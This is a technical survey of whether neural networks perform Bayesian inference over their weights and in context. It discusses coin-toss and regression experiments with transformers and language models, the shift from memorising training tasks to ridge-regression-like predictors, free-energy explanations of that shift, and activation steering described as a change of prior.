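The experiments used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. Each model was given a list of observations and repeatedly generated continuations of it. One statistic measured whether the average of the generated values drifted. Another measured whether a generated value was more closely related to the next value than to later ones. The comparison range for each statistic contained 95% of the results calculated from an exact Bayesian predictor's sequences.

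| Experiment | Observations in the prompt | Generated observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models inside the range; GPT-4 outside for biases of 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a Gaussian with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly outside |
| Symptoms and diseases, described in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both outside |

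The comparison needs a prior, but with this many observations it makes little difference which prior is used. In one coin experiment, changing the prior moved the range by about 0.0001.

A further test checked whether uncertainty about the coin shrinks fast enough as the prompt gets longer. It estimated uncertainty from the generated sequences, much as predictive Monte Carlo does. Uncertainty shrank at close to the Bayesian rate in GPT-3 and Mistral, but too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt was short.

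Falck and colleagues conclude that the tests falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. In the coin tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which is additional training that makes a model follow instructions, may be responsible. Instruction tuning does not simply minimise next-token loss, so the argument that training favours the posterior predictive may no longer apply.

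The conclusion is too broad, because only Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data must have the martingale property. The exact Bayesian predictor for a Markov chain would fail the same test, because its next prediction depends on the latest token. Order matters in most of the text that language models learn from, so their task priors may well include sources that change over time. The tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction with an exchangeable prior, but not with every other prior. However, one could excuse almost any behaviour by appealing to an unspecified prior.

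Falck and colleagues point out a related problem with long generated sequences. If a model has a chance p of leaving the task at each step, the chance that it does so within m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 1%, that is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. They therefore kept most of the generated sequences short and removed outliers.

Prior-data fitted networks make a useful comparison because researchers usually train them on exchangeable data. *Position* (2025), which argues for wider use of these networks, reports a small exploration in which the predictions became slightly too confident on average for the first few generated points, which violates the property. The predictions were stable after that.

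### How much the violations cost

Chlon and colleagues give the main reply to Falck and colleagues. They accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, but argue that the size of the error matters more than its existence. They measure the error by the extra logarithmic loss.

Suppose the correct prediction is 0.68, and a model predicts 0.60 when the examples come in one order and 0.76 when they come in another. The average of the two predictions is correct, but using either order alone adds about 0.02 bits of expected loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average extra loss from using a single order always equals the extra loss of the order-averaged prediction plus the loss added by not averaging.

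After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B had an extra loss of 0.020 bits on the next toss, and the 14B version had 0.011 bits. For sequences of four symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The models' predictions were mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution to avoid probabilities of zero. Averaging the 7B model's predictions over different orders of the tosses reduced the gap for coins to about 0.002 bits, though this figure uses the divergence in the other direction. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from the order of the tosses.

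A loss of 0.020 bits corresponds to an average error of about four percentage points in the predicted probability. It is also about seven times the exact Bayesian predictor's loss at that point from not knowing the coin's bias.

Chlon and colleagues also checked whether the models were doing something simpler, such as predicting each symbol with its observed frequency. After 256 tosses, this hardly differs from Bayesian prediction, so a close match to the Bayesian reference is little evidence against the simpler rule. After four tosses, the difference is large. For example, if all four were heads, the frequency rule gives tails a probability of zero. At that length, the models' order-averaged predictions were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies.

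Experiments with small transformers trained from scratch suggest that the order effects come from position encoding. The order of the tosses did not affect the models' predictions when they had no information about token positions, but small order effects appeared with each of four standard ways of encoding position.

This reply does not remove the problem in the drug trial. Chlon and colleagues scored predictions after prompts from known sources. Falck and colleagues studied what happens when a model is repeatedly fed its own output, where small errors can add up. A model can predict the next patient well and still fill in the next 50 poorly. For the same reason, it is unclear whether predictive Monte Carlo would work on language models.

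### What the updates look like

Some experiments track a model's predictions after each coin toss. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every language model they tested favoured heads before any tosses were in the prompt. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Adding example tosses to the prompt affected the predictions more than stating the bias did.

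Gupta and colleagues also showed models 100 tosses from a coin whose bias changed halfway from 0.75 to 0.25. Ordinary Bayesian updating counts every toss equally. It matched the models' predictions better when they multiplied the old counts by a number γ slightly below 1 before adding each new toss. With γ = 0.9, for example, a toss from 20 steps ago counts 12% as much as the latest one.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most errors come from poor priors. But the models give less weight to older tosses, so the order of the tosses affects their predictions. This is wrong for a coin with a fixed bias, but it would be reasonable for a Bayesian who expects the bias to change, as it did in this experiment.

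*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on coins with fixed biases, revealing one toss per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, and the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Poor priors cannot easily explain these errors, because a broad prior has very little influence after 100 tosses. Presenting the same tosses in a single prompt also changed the predictions, mainly for the smaller models.

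Another of their tasks tested inference about the latent variable separately from prediction. A model saw up to 50 film ratings from one user, estimated which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their rating predictions. A Bayesian predictor's rating prediction follows directly from its probabilities for the four types.

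The language models that Falck, Chlon, Gupta, Samanta and their colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may make smaller or different errors.

*Martingale Score* (2025) adapts the martingale idea to the reasoning of language models by comparing a model's belief before and after it reasons about a question. A Bayesian's initial belief should not predict the direction in which new evidence will move it. The score comes from a regression of the change in belief on the initial belief, and the slope should be zero for a Bayesian. The slope is positive if the model tends to become surer of whatever it initially believed. Unlike the test by Falck and colleagues, this test does not require exchangeable data.

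All these tests hold the network's weights fixed and examine what it does with a prompt, so they can't show how the weights were chosen. For example, the hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR would match the exact Bayesian predictor perfectly, even though its weights did not come from SGD.

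## When both inferences are present: regression tasks solved from examples in the prompt

A transformer can solve a regression problem by inferring its coefficients from worked examples in the prompt. If every training sequence came from a fixed list of tasks, the network could use either that list or the wider distribution the list was drawn from as its task prior. Either way, it would be doing inference in context. The weights that training reaches determine which prior its predictions reflect, so the same experiment also raises the question of inference over weights.

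### Two predictors for the same prompt

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) define a task t as a list of eight coefficients. Each example in the prompt pairs eight random input features, x, with an output y, which equals t · x (the sum of each feature multiplied by its coefficient) plus random noise. Before training, the researchers draw M tasks from a standard Gaussian distribution. For each training sequence, they pick one of these tasks at random and generate up to 16 examples with new inputs and new noise, so the same tasks recur in different sequences.

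The *memorising predictor* takes the M training tasks as its prior, with equal probability for each. Its estimate of the coefficients is the posterior mean,

t̂_mem = Σ_i p_i t_i, with p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − t_i · x_j)² / 2σ²),

where i runs over the training tasks, j runs over the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A task that fits the examples badly soon has almost no influence on the average.

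The *generalising predictor* takes the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior. Its posterior mean is the formula for ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

t̂_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X holds the inputs (one row per example), y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Both predictors multiply the next input by their estimated coefficients to predict its output.

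Suppose there is only one feature, the noise variance is 0.25, and the two training tasks have coefficients 0.5 and −1. If the prompt contains a single example with input 1 and output 1, the memorising estimate is about 0.5 and the ridge estimate is 0.8. After ten such examples, the ridge estimate rises to 0.98, but the memorising estimate is still 0.5 because that is the training coefficient closest to 1.

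### Why Raventós and colleagues wrote "non-Bayesian"

For each value of M, Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the memorising predictor. Its error was close to the minimum on training tasks, but well above that of ridge regression on new ones. The memorising predictor itself approaches ridge regression as M grows, since a long enough list of tasks resembles the whole Gaussian, but the transformer approached ridge regression with far fewer tasks.

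They then varied the number of training sequences per task and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, extra training moved the network towards the memorising predictor, but above it, the network moved towards ridge regression, even on prompts from the training tasks.

Networks above the threshold came to resemble ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor has the lowest expected training loss for any finite M. Minimising the training loss therefore cannot explain the resemblance.

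"Non-Bayesian" refers to this departure from the predictor whose prior is the list of training tasks. It does not mean that the network stopped making Bayesian predictions from its prompt. With few training tasks, its predictions were close to the posterior mean under that prior. With many, they were close to ridge regression, which is exactly the posterior mean under the Gaussian prior.

Raventós and colleagues also repeated the experiment with tasks from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not the best predictor. Above the threshold, the network learned the best predictor for that distribution. It had therefore learned the shape of the wider distribution from a finite sample of tasks, rather than using ridge regression whatever the data.

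One possible explanation is that the transformer has memorised the training tasks only roughly. This was tested by replacing each task in the memorising predictor's prior with a narrow Gaussian centred on that task, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor.

The threshold also depended on the network. For a smaller, four-layer transformer, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. A list of 8,192 tasks is therefore above the small network's threshold but below the large one's, although the task prior in the data is the same for both. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while making the small network deeper or wider raised it. These changes affect which reference predictor training reaches, which is the part of the problem that concerns weights, but they leave both predictors unchanged.

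Aswadi and colleagues saw the same shift in the task posteriors they recovered with predictive Monte Carlo. For urns, the shift was visible only in these posteriors, not in next-token predictions at the prompt length they used.

### Ridge regression as a stage in training

A network can also behave like ridge regression for part of its training and then stop doing so. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal had noticed signs of this, and Carroll and colleagues studied it in a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights. They trained the network separately on lists of different lengths, for 150,000 steps each, starting from the same initial weights each time.

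| Training tasks, M | During training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 | mostly straight towards the memorising predictor | memorising |
| 16 to 128 | towards ridge regression, then away from it | memorising |
| 182 and 256 | towards ridge regression, then partly away | between the two |
| 362 or more | towards ridge regression | ridge regression |

The detour appears in the error on new tasks. This error was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and about 14,700 steps with 128 tasks, then rose as the network specialised in its training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues saw the same detour in the recovered task posteriors, with 32 tasks for regression and urns and eight for Markov chains.

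Carroll and colleagues also reduced the predictions of all their networks, at every stage of training, to two dimensions, so that each network traced a path. As M increased towards the threshold, the paths bent more strongly towards ridge regression before turning to the memorising predictor. This method can produce curved paths even from random motion, so they treated the bends as evidence only because the bends coincided with the changes in error on new tasks.

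To explain the detour, they turned to the free-energy formula, which trades loss against the local learning coefficient λ. One region of weight space contains the settings that approximate ridge regression, and another contains those that approximate the memorising predictor. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the posterior odds on the memorising region is

n ΔL − Δλ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is, and Δλ is how much higher its local learning coefficient is.

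To illustrate, suppose the loss gap is 0.01 and the complexity gap is 50. With 10,000 examples, the memorising solution gains 100 from its better fit and incurs a penalty of about 460 for its complexity, so the posterior strongly favours ridge regression. The gain and the penalty are equal at about 54,500 examples. With 100,000 examples, the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is about 576, so the posterior strongly favours the memorising solution.

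A longer list of tasks delays the switch, because the two predictors become more alike and the loss gap shrinks. If the loss gap were 0.001 and the complexity gap stayed at 50, the switch would come near n = 671,000. With a very short list, the memorising solution should have both lower loss and lower complexity, so it should be favoured from the start.

Carroll and colleagues tested this by estimating λ for the fully trained networks. Networks that had memorised a short list had a lower λ̂ than those that had learned ridge regression. The estimate rose with M and passed the ridge value at about the list length where the detours began. Above 32 tasks, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because those networks only partly implemented the memorising predictor.

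They claim only that training resembles Bayesian selection between solutions, not that SGD performs it. (The n in the formula counts examples, not training steps.) They suggest that training obeys some as yet unknown principle in which the loss and λ are central.

The explanation also fails above the threshold. If the memorising solution has any advantage in loss, n ΔL eventually exceeds Δλ log n, and the posterior should switch to that solution. But the networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues list four possible reasons: too little capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian selection. Their preliminary tests did not settle which is right.

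### Weighting the two predictors by a posterior

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into a formula for the network's actual predictions. They studied regression, urns and a classification task. For a context c and a possible next item b, their formula is

h(b | c) = P_mem × m(b | c) + (1 − P_mem) × g(b | c),

where m and g are the predictions of the memorising and generalising predictors. P_mem is the posterior probability of the memorising predictor given the training data. It depends on the number of training steps N and on the list of tasks, but not on the prompt:

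log [P_mem / (1 − P_mem)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) log 2.

ΔL is again the gap in loss on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and counting the bits. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

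They fitted the other three numbers to the network's predictions:

- α sets how far evidence from training falls short of growing in proportion to the number of steps. If α were 0.5, for example, four times as many steps would provide only twice as much evidence.
- β sets how strongly complexity counts against a predictor.
- γ converts training steps into units of evidence.

The formula is derived from inference over weights, in which the posterior probability of a predictor is the total posterior probability of all weight settings that implement it. Wurgaft and colleagues then replace the number of training steps with a smaller "effective" number, because SGD learns less from its data than an ideal Bayesian would.

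Early in training, the memorising predictor's complexity penalty outweighs the evidence for it, so the formula gives most of the probability to the generalising predictor. Evidence for the memorising predictor then accumulates until it outweighs the penalty. When the list of tasks is long, the penalty is large and the two predictors differ little in loss, so the switch may need much more training than the network gets.

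Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ using 11 training runs, with lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. They used 80% of the combinations of list length and training time for fitting and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 versions of the experiments, varying context length, task size and network width. For regression, the mean R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

When the list is long, the two predictors give similar predictions, so almost any mixture of them would fit well. Each network's position between the two predictors is stronger evidence. In regression, this position had a correlation of 0.99 with P_mem, even though the formula had not been fitted to it.

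The formula also predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising would grow faster than the number of tasks. Networks trained on shorter lists of urns followed this prediction. Those trained on 256 and 512 urns, for 2 million and 10 million steps, moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

The formula allows for only two predictors, so Wurgaft and colleagues left out the earliest part of training, when the network resembles neither. They fitted and tested it only on prompts from training tasks, although the two predictors differ most on new tasks. The size of a compressed file is also a crude measure of how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. In three versions of the classification task, the formula worked only after they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five.

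The networks also tended to stop short of full memorisation when the learning rate was constant, although the formula implies that they should eventually reach it. Lowering the learning rate during training could bring them closer to the predicted path, but the effect was fragile. In regression, it appeared when the learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 500 steps, but not when the rise took 5,000 steps.

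### Do networks above the threshold ever leave ridge regression?

Raventós and colleagues reported that with long lists of tasks, the network's distance from ridge regression kept shrinking. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this account. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, they found that the network approached ridge regression and the memorising predictor at once, but approached the memorising one faster. They think such networks would probably turn away from ridge regression if trained for long enough.

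Raventós and colleagues had already looked for a delayed turn towards the memorising predictor by training their small network for 2 million steps, four times as long as before. The threshold did not move. Below it, the time at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as the square root of M, but this pattern broke down near the threshold. They took this as evidence of a real change in how training proceeds, though no finite run can prove that a network would never move away from ridge regression. Approaching the memorising predictor faster also does not guarantee that a network will eventually switch to it.

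*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports evidence of a limit on memorising Markov chains. With more than about 256 training chains, the network memorised only some of them. Extrapolating the trend suggests it would memorise none beyond about 5,000. If a network cannot implement the memorising predictor for a long list, the free-energy formula gives no reason to expect a switch, because the lower-loss solution is not available. But the trend alone does not show whether the obstacle is the network's capacity or the way SGD trains it.

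### Whether a good fit makes training Bayesian

Wurgaft and colleagues use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best response to a problem under given constraints. They conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if one assumes inefficient use of training data and a bias towards simple predictors. They do not claim to have observed SGD sampling from a posterior.

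The second assumption substantially changes Bayes' rule. For an exact Bayesian learner, evidence grows in proportion to the amount of data, which means α = 0. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed α from the formula, it predicted that memorisation would come much too early. If the formula were written as a tempered posterior, the factor that multiplies n would have to shrink during training.

The blended predictions are also hard to reconcile with the idea that each training run is a draw from the posterior. If P_mem is 0.5 and the posterior contains only memorising and generalising weights, half the runs should end with each kind. Averaging the predictions of many such runs would give the even mixture in the formula. But Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to individual networks, each of which made intermediate predictions by itself. The weights of such a network are neither the memorising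 kind nor the generalising kind, so the derivation gives them no probability.

A direct test would be to train many networks on the same list from different initial weights and count how many memorise, as Mingard and colleagues did for image classifiers. The fit by Wurgaft and colleagues does not provide this count, and neither do the runs by Carroll and colleagues, which all started from the same initial weights.

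Other explanations of the detour don't use a posterior over weights. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the generalising predictor is approximately the memorising one with only its low-degree terms kept. A network still learning the memorising predictor can therefore look like ridge regression because it has not yet fitted the higher-degree terms. On this account the detour is a form of underfitting, and transformers follow the same pattern as the simpler models in the theory.

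*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives similar behaviour from the equations of gradient descent. With 10 training tasks, the error on test prompts rises while the model memorises its training prompts, but with 100 tasks the test error falls throughout training.

A high R² therefore shows that a posterior with three adjustable numbers describes the path of training well, but not that the posterior is the reason for the path, since accounts based on gradient descent alone lead to the same broad pattern. The formula is useful for predicting when a network will memorise, whichever account is right.

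### One model for both inferences

The coin example shows how the two inferences fit together in an exact Bayesian learner. Take settings A and B of the weights again, which give the two-coin and the uniform-prior predictions. In the experiment by Feder and Urbanke, the two-coin prior was worth 2.29 bits over 256 predictions. Ten training sequences of that length would therefore favour A over B by about 23 bits on average, or odds of roughly 8 million to 1. (A sequence of only three tosses provides about one two-thousandth as much evidence.)

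This evidence about the weights accumulates across training sequences, but a network with setting A still assigns even odds to the two coins at the start of the eleventh sequence.

The full model has two levels. Suppose each weight setting w makes exact Bayesian predictions under its own task prior, π_w. Let s_1 to s_n be the training sequences, θ_1 to θ_n their latent tasks, c a new context and θ its latent task. Then the joint probability of everything is

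φ(w) × [π_w(θ_1) p(s_1 | θ_1)] × … × [π_w(θ_n) p(s_n | θ_n)] × π_w(θ) p(c | θ).

At the upper level, the weight prior φ(w) applies once to the whole collection. At the lower level, each sequence has its own task. Averaging over a sequence's possible tasks leaves q_w(s_i), the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the whole sequence. The weight posterior after training is then

p(w | D) ∝ φ(w) × q_w(s_1) × … × q_w(s_n),

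which is the earlier formula for inference over weights. If the weights are known, the earlier formula for inference in context gives the task posterior for c, with π_w as the task prior.

An exact learner is uncertain about both w and θ, and the prompt is evidence about both. Before predicting, it would update its beliefs about the weights again:

p(w | D, c) ∝ p(w | D) × q_w(c).

Bayesian inference over weights would then average the predictions q_w(b | c) over this new posterior. A trained network has a single setting, ŵ, and outputs q_ŵ(b | c). It can use the prompt to update its inference about the task, but the prompt does not change ŵ.

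The difference is usually negligible after a large training set, but it matters when the prompt is very unlike the training data. Suppose the learner has seen the ten training sequences and then receives a prompt with 129 heads and 128 tails. This prompt is about 79 bits more probable under B than under A, which outweighs the 23 bits favoring A from training. The exact learner would switch to B and give heads a probability of 0.50. A network fixed at A would give heads a probability of 0.68, the same as after heads, heads, tails, because both prompts have one more head than tails.

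Regression is similar when the prompt comes from a task outside the training list. An exact learner that still gave some probability to the ridge solution would shift towards it as examples accumulated. A network that had learned the memorising predictor would keep averaging the tasks on its list. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, P_mem also stays constant throughout a prompt. Exact inference would instead multiply the odds on the memorising predictor by m(c)/g(c), the ratio of the probabilities that the two predictors assign to the prompt.

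A network with fixed weights can still infer which prior applies if its training data included sequences from more than one. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of sources, without revealing which family had produced each sequence. The exact Bayesian predictor infers the family from the context along with the other unknowns. After four tokens, the four-layer transformers were within about 0.005 bits of this predictor. Because the family was part of the latent task, the networks could infer it without any change to their weights. If the coin training set had contained equal numbers of two-coin and uniform sequences, a well-trained network would also predict about 0.50 after 129 heads and 128 tails.

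## Conclusions that do not carry over from one inference to the other

An exact two-level learner performs both inference over weights and inference in context, and the two are consistent. Real networks can perform either one without the other, and the table gives a case for each combination.

| | Infers a latent task from the prompt | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen roughly as by a posterior | A transformer with weights drawn from the exact posterior after 10,000 two-coin sequences (an idealised case) | The image classifiers that Izmailov and colleagues sampled with HMC |
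| Weights chosen in some other way | Transformers with weights set by hand to perform ridge regression | Digit classifiers trained with SGD on partly random labels |

The first cell describes an idealised network because the experiments on regression transformers did not count how often independent training runs reach each solution. The digit classifiers in the last cell come from Mingard and colleagues, whose SGD runs no longer matched the posterior once some labels were random.

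### From weights to prompts

A network whose weights are an exact draw from the weight posterior might still infer nothing from a prompt. The HMC classifiers, for instance, cannot take worked examples as input.

A posterior over weights exists for any training set, but a network learns to infer a task from its prompt only if the task varied between training sequences. If a single coin had produced every training sequence, examples in the prompt would not help a transformer predict the next flip.

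### Ridge regression with weights set by hand

Inference in context also does not imply inference over weights. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer with suitable weights performs ridge regression on the examples in its prompt. They specified the weights in the proof, so there was no training set and therefore no posterior over the weights.

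Each attention layer in their construction performs one step of gradient descent on the ridge-regression loss. The descent adjusts a list of estimated coefficients in the activations, while the transformer's own weights stay as written. The last layer multiplies the finished coefficients by the new input. To keep the error in the prediction below ε, the transformer needs about

2κ log(R/ε) + 1

layers. R is the largest prediction the setting allows, and κ measures how unevenly the examples cover the different directions of the input space, after allowing for the penalty on large coefficients. With κ = 5, an error of R/1,000 takes 71 layers, and each further factor of ten takes about 23 more.

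With the right penalty, a deep enough transformer of this kind can therefore approximate the exact Bayesian prediction for a Gaussian prior to any desired accuracy. Bai and colleagues used a simplified form of attention, and their proof does not show that SGD would find these weights. But one such network is enough to show that accurate inference in context is possible without inference over weights.

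### When one inference fails

Negative results do not carry over either. Pituk and colleagues found that common approximations to the weight posterior update incoherently, and Falck and colleagues found that language models violate the martingale property, but neither result applies to the other kind of inference.

A trained network can make exact Bayesian predictions even if SGD does not sample from the posterior over its weights. Suppose a million weight settings all compute the exact two-coin predictions, and the weight posterior is spread evenly over them, but SGD reaches the same one in every run. SGD then fails completely as a sampler, but the network still gives heads the correct probability of 0.68 after heads, heads, tails.

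The reverse case arises with an architecture that takes only the latest toss as input. Even an exact draw from its weight posterior predicts poorly, because no setting of the weights can use the earlier tosses. A language model may fail a coherence test because its architecture has a similar limit, or because order matters in its training data. Neither cause would show how SGD selected among the available weights.

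### A bias towards simple networks is not a belief in simple tasks

Random weights tend to produce simple functions. This is a fact about the prior over weights, so it does not imply that a trained network's prior over tasks favors simple tasks.

In the regression experiments, a bias towards simple predictors favours the predictor whose prior covers the larger and less orderly set of tasks. The simpler predictor is the generalising one, and its task prior is a Gaussian over eight coefficients, which puts all its probability on lists of eight irregular numbers and none on tasks where a coefficient is exactly zero. The memorising predictor is more complex, although its prior contains only the few training tasks.

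Different interventions affect the two inferences:

| Intervention | Inference over weights | Inference in context |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, initial weights, weight decay | changes the weight prior | leaves the reference predictors alone, but can change which one the network matches |
| Mix of training tasks | changes the evidence | changes the task prior that training favours |
| Prompt | no effect, since the weights are fixed | changes the evidence about the task |

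In an example of the second row, Bai and colleagues trained transformers on regression tasks with a noise level of 0.1, 0.5 or a mixture of both. The best ridge penalty is larger when the examples are noisier. The transformers trained at a single noise level predicted almost optimally at that level, but less well at the other. The one trained on the mixture came close to the best possible error at both levels, and did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty.

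*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a procedure like least squares suits a prior over linear functions, while decision trees or language tasks may require a different procedure. Doing well on new prompts from familiar tasks is therefore a separate problem from doing well on new tasks.

The answers a network trains on also matter, even when the tasks stay the same. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on new data. In its task, a user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds, based on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The model recommends a flight each round and then sees the user's choice.

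One version of the language model Gemma-2 9B was fine-tuned to give the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another to give the user's true choices. On new users, the first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the one in three expected by chance. The true choices may be harder to learn from because the early rounds often provide too little evidence to predict them.

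Researchers trying to recover a network's world model, its representation of the process behind its data, could draw the wrong conclusions if they vary the prompt when they need to retrain the network, or the reverse. For example, many language models favour heads before they have seen any coin tosses. Varying the prompt shows how quickly evidence overrides this preference. To find out whether the preference came from the training text or the architecture, a researcher would have to retrain the model with one of them changed.

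Each belief state that Shai and colleagues decoded from activations gives the probable state of a process at one point in one sequence. The next token may overturn that estimate, so it is not a conclusion about the process in general. The rules by which the process moves between states are the same in every sequence. The network has to learn them in training, and a prompt cannot change the weights that encode them.

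### Calibrated networks that disagree

When a network gives heads a probability of 0.8, that probability expresses uncertainty about the next toss. Uncertainty about the weights is separate and shows up as disagreement among networks that fit the training data equally well. A network's probability for the next toss can be correct even when uncertainty about the weights is large.

Suppose a letter and a number precede every sequence of coin tosses. In training, a coin with a 0.8 probability of heads always comes with A and 1, and a coin with a 0.2 probability of heads always comes with B and 2. One network has learned to identify the coin from the letter, and another from the number. They make identical predictions on every training sequence, and both are calibrated, since heads comes up 80% of the time when they give it a probability of 0.8.

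For a new sequence marked A and 2, the first network gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. If the letter is what identifies the coin, the first network is still perfectly calibrated on such sequences, but its output doesn't show that an equally well-supported network would predict the opposite.

If the weight posterior is split equally between the two networks, the averaged prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.72 bits because the toss is random. The other 0.28 bits come from the disagreement between the networks. More training sequences of the original kind would never reduce that part, but one long sequence marked A and 2 would remove almost all of it.

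In the two-coin example without marks, by contrast, well-trained networks all agree, and the whole spread comes from uncertainty about the coin and its next toss.

Wilson and Izmailov explain that averaging over a weight posterior expresses an inability to tell hypotheses apart with limited data, so the average collapses onto a single model as data accumulate. In a small regression problem, they found that averaging 50 separately trained networks approximated the result from 5,000 HMC samples more closely than variational inference did. Variational inference was overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data.

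The networks averaged in an ensemble need not be draws from the posterior. With only a handful of networks, picking good ones that differ from one another is better than sampling and risking near-duplicates. A successful ensemble is therefore weak evidence that SGD samples from the posterior.

The spread over next tokens is also distinct from the task posterior. Someone can be unsure how much a traveller cares about price and still be certain which flight to recommend, if one flight is better in every respect. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the two separately by decoding each model's belief about the user's preferences from its activations. How closely this belief matched the Bayesian assistant's did not predict how closely the model's probabilities for the three flights matched the assistant's.

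### Is a prompt a change to the weights?

These distinctions would matter less if prompting and fine-tuning were the same kind of update. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) appears to support this equivalence by proving that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change to its weights.

In each block of a transformer, an attention layer combines information from different tokens and passes the result to an ordinary network, whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for a question on its own, and a′ its output for the same question after a prompt. Dherin and colleagues define

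ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², it follows that (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′. The block therefore gives the same output with the prompt and the old weights as with no prompt and the new weights. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time also produces a series of weight changes that looks like gradient descent.

However, the network never computes ΔW. ΔW also depends on a, so a different question after the same prompt requires a different change, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every later input. The theorem holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it cannot explain why some networks respond to prompts in a Bayesian way. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can rewrite any series of weight changes as gradient descent on some loss. They recover a real gradient descent step on a least-squares loss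 only for simplified attention with specially chosen weights.

### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a unified account of two ways to control a language model. One is prompting, and the other is *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In their account, examples in the prompt provide evidence for a latent concept, such as a persona, and steering changes the concept's prior. The log odds on the concept are

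am + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the log prior odds without steering. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

Researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each answered as a persona such as a narcissist would answer it. They then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in the same character. A formula fitted to the results at other steering strengths predicted the model's probabilities at the strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98 averaged over five personas.

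The formula also predicts how many examples make the persona more probable than not (r = 0.97). For instance, if b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it takes 16 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 4.

The model's weights stay fixed, so both methods are forms of inference in context. This formula is easy to confuse with the one Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to the course of training, which also contains γN^(1−α). In that formula, N counts training steps and the evidence is the training set.

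Calling steering a change of prior is partly a choice of description, because steering adds a constant to the log odds, and that constant could equally be counted as extra evidence. The account also covers only concepts that are either present or absent, and steering had no clear effect in some models.

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect to steering. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. For most of their tasks, they compared what a one-layer addition contributed to the activations at 40 positions, half of them in an unrelated passage. The contributions almost always lay along a single direction. On tasks without a hidden trigger, a directly trained steering vector did as well as LoRA or better.

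*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems for almost every combination of model and dataset.

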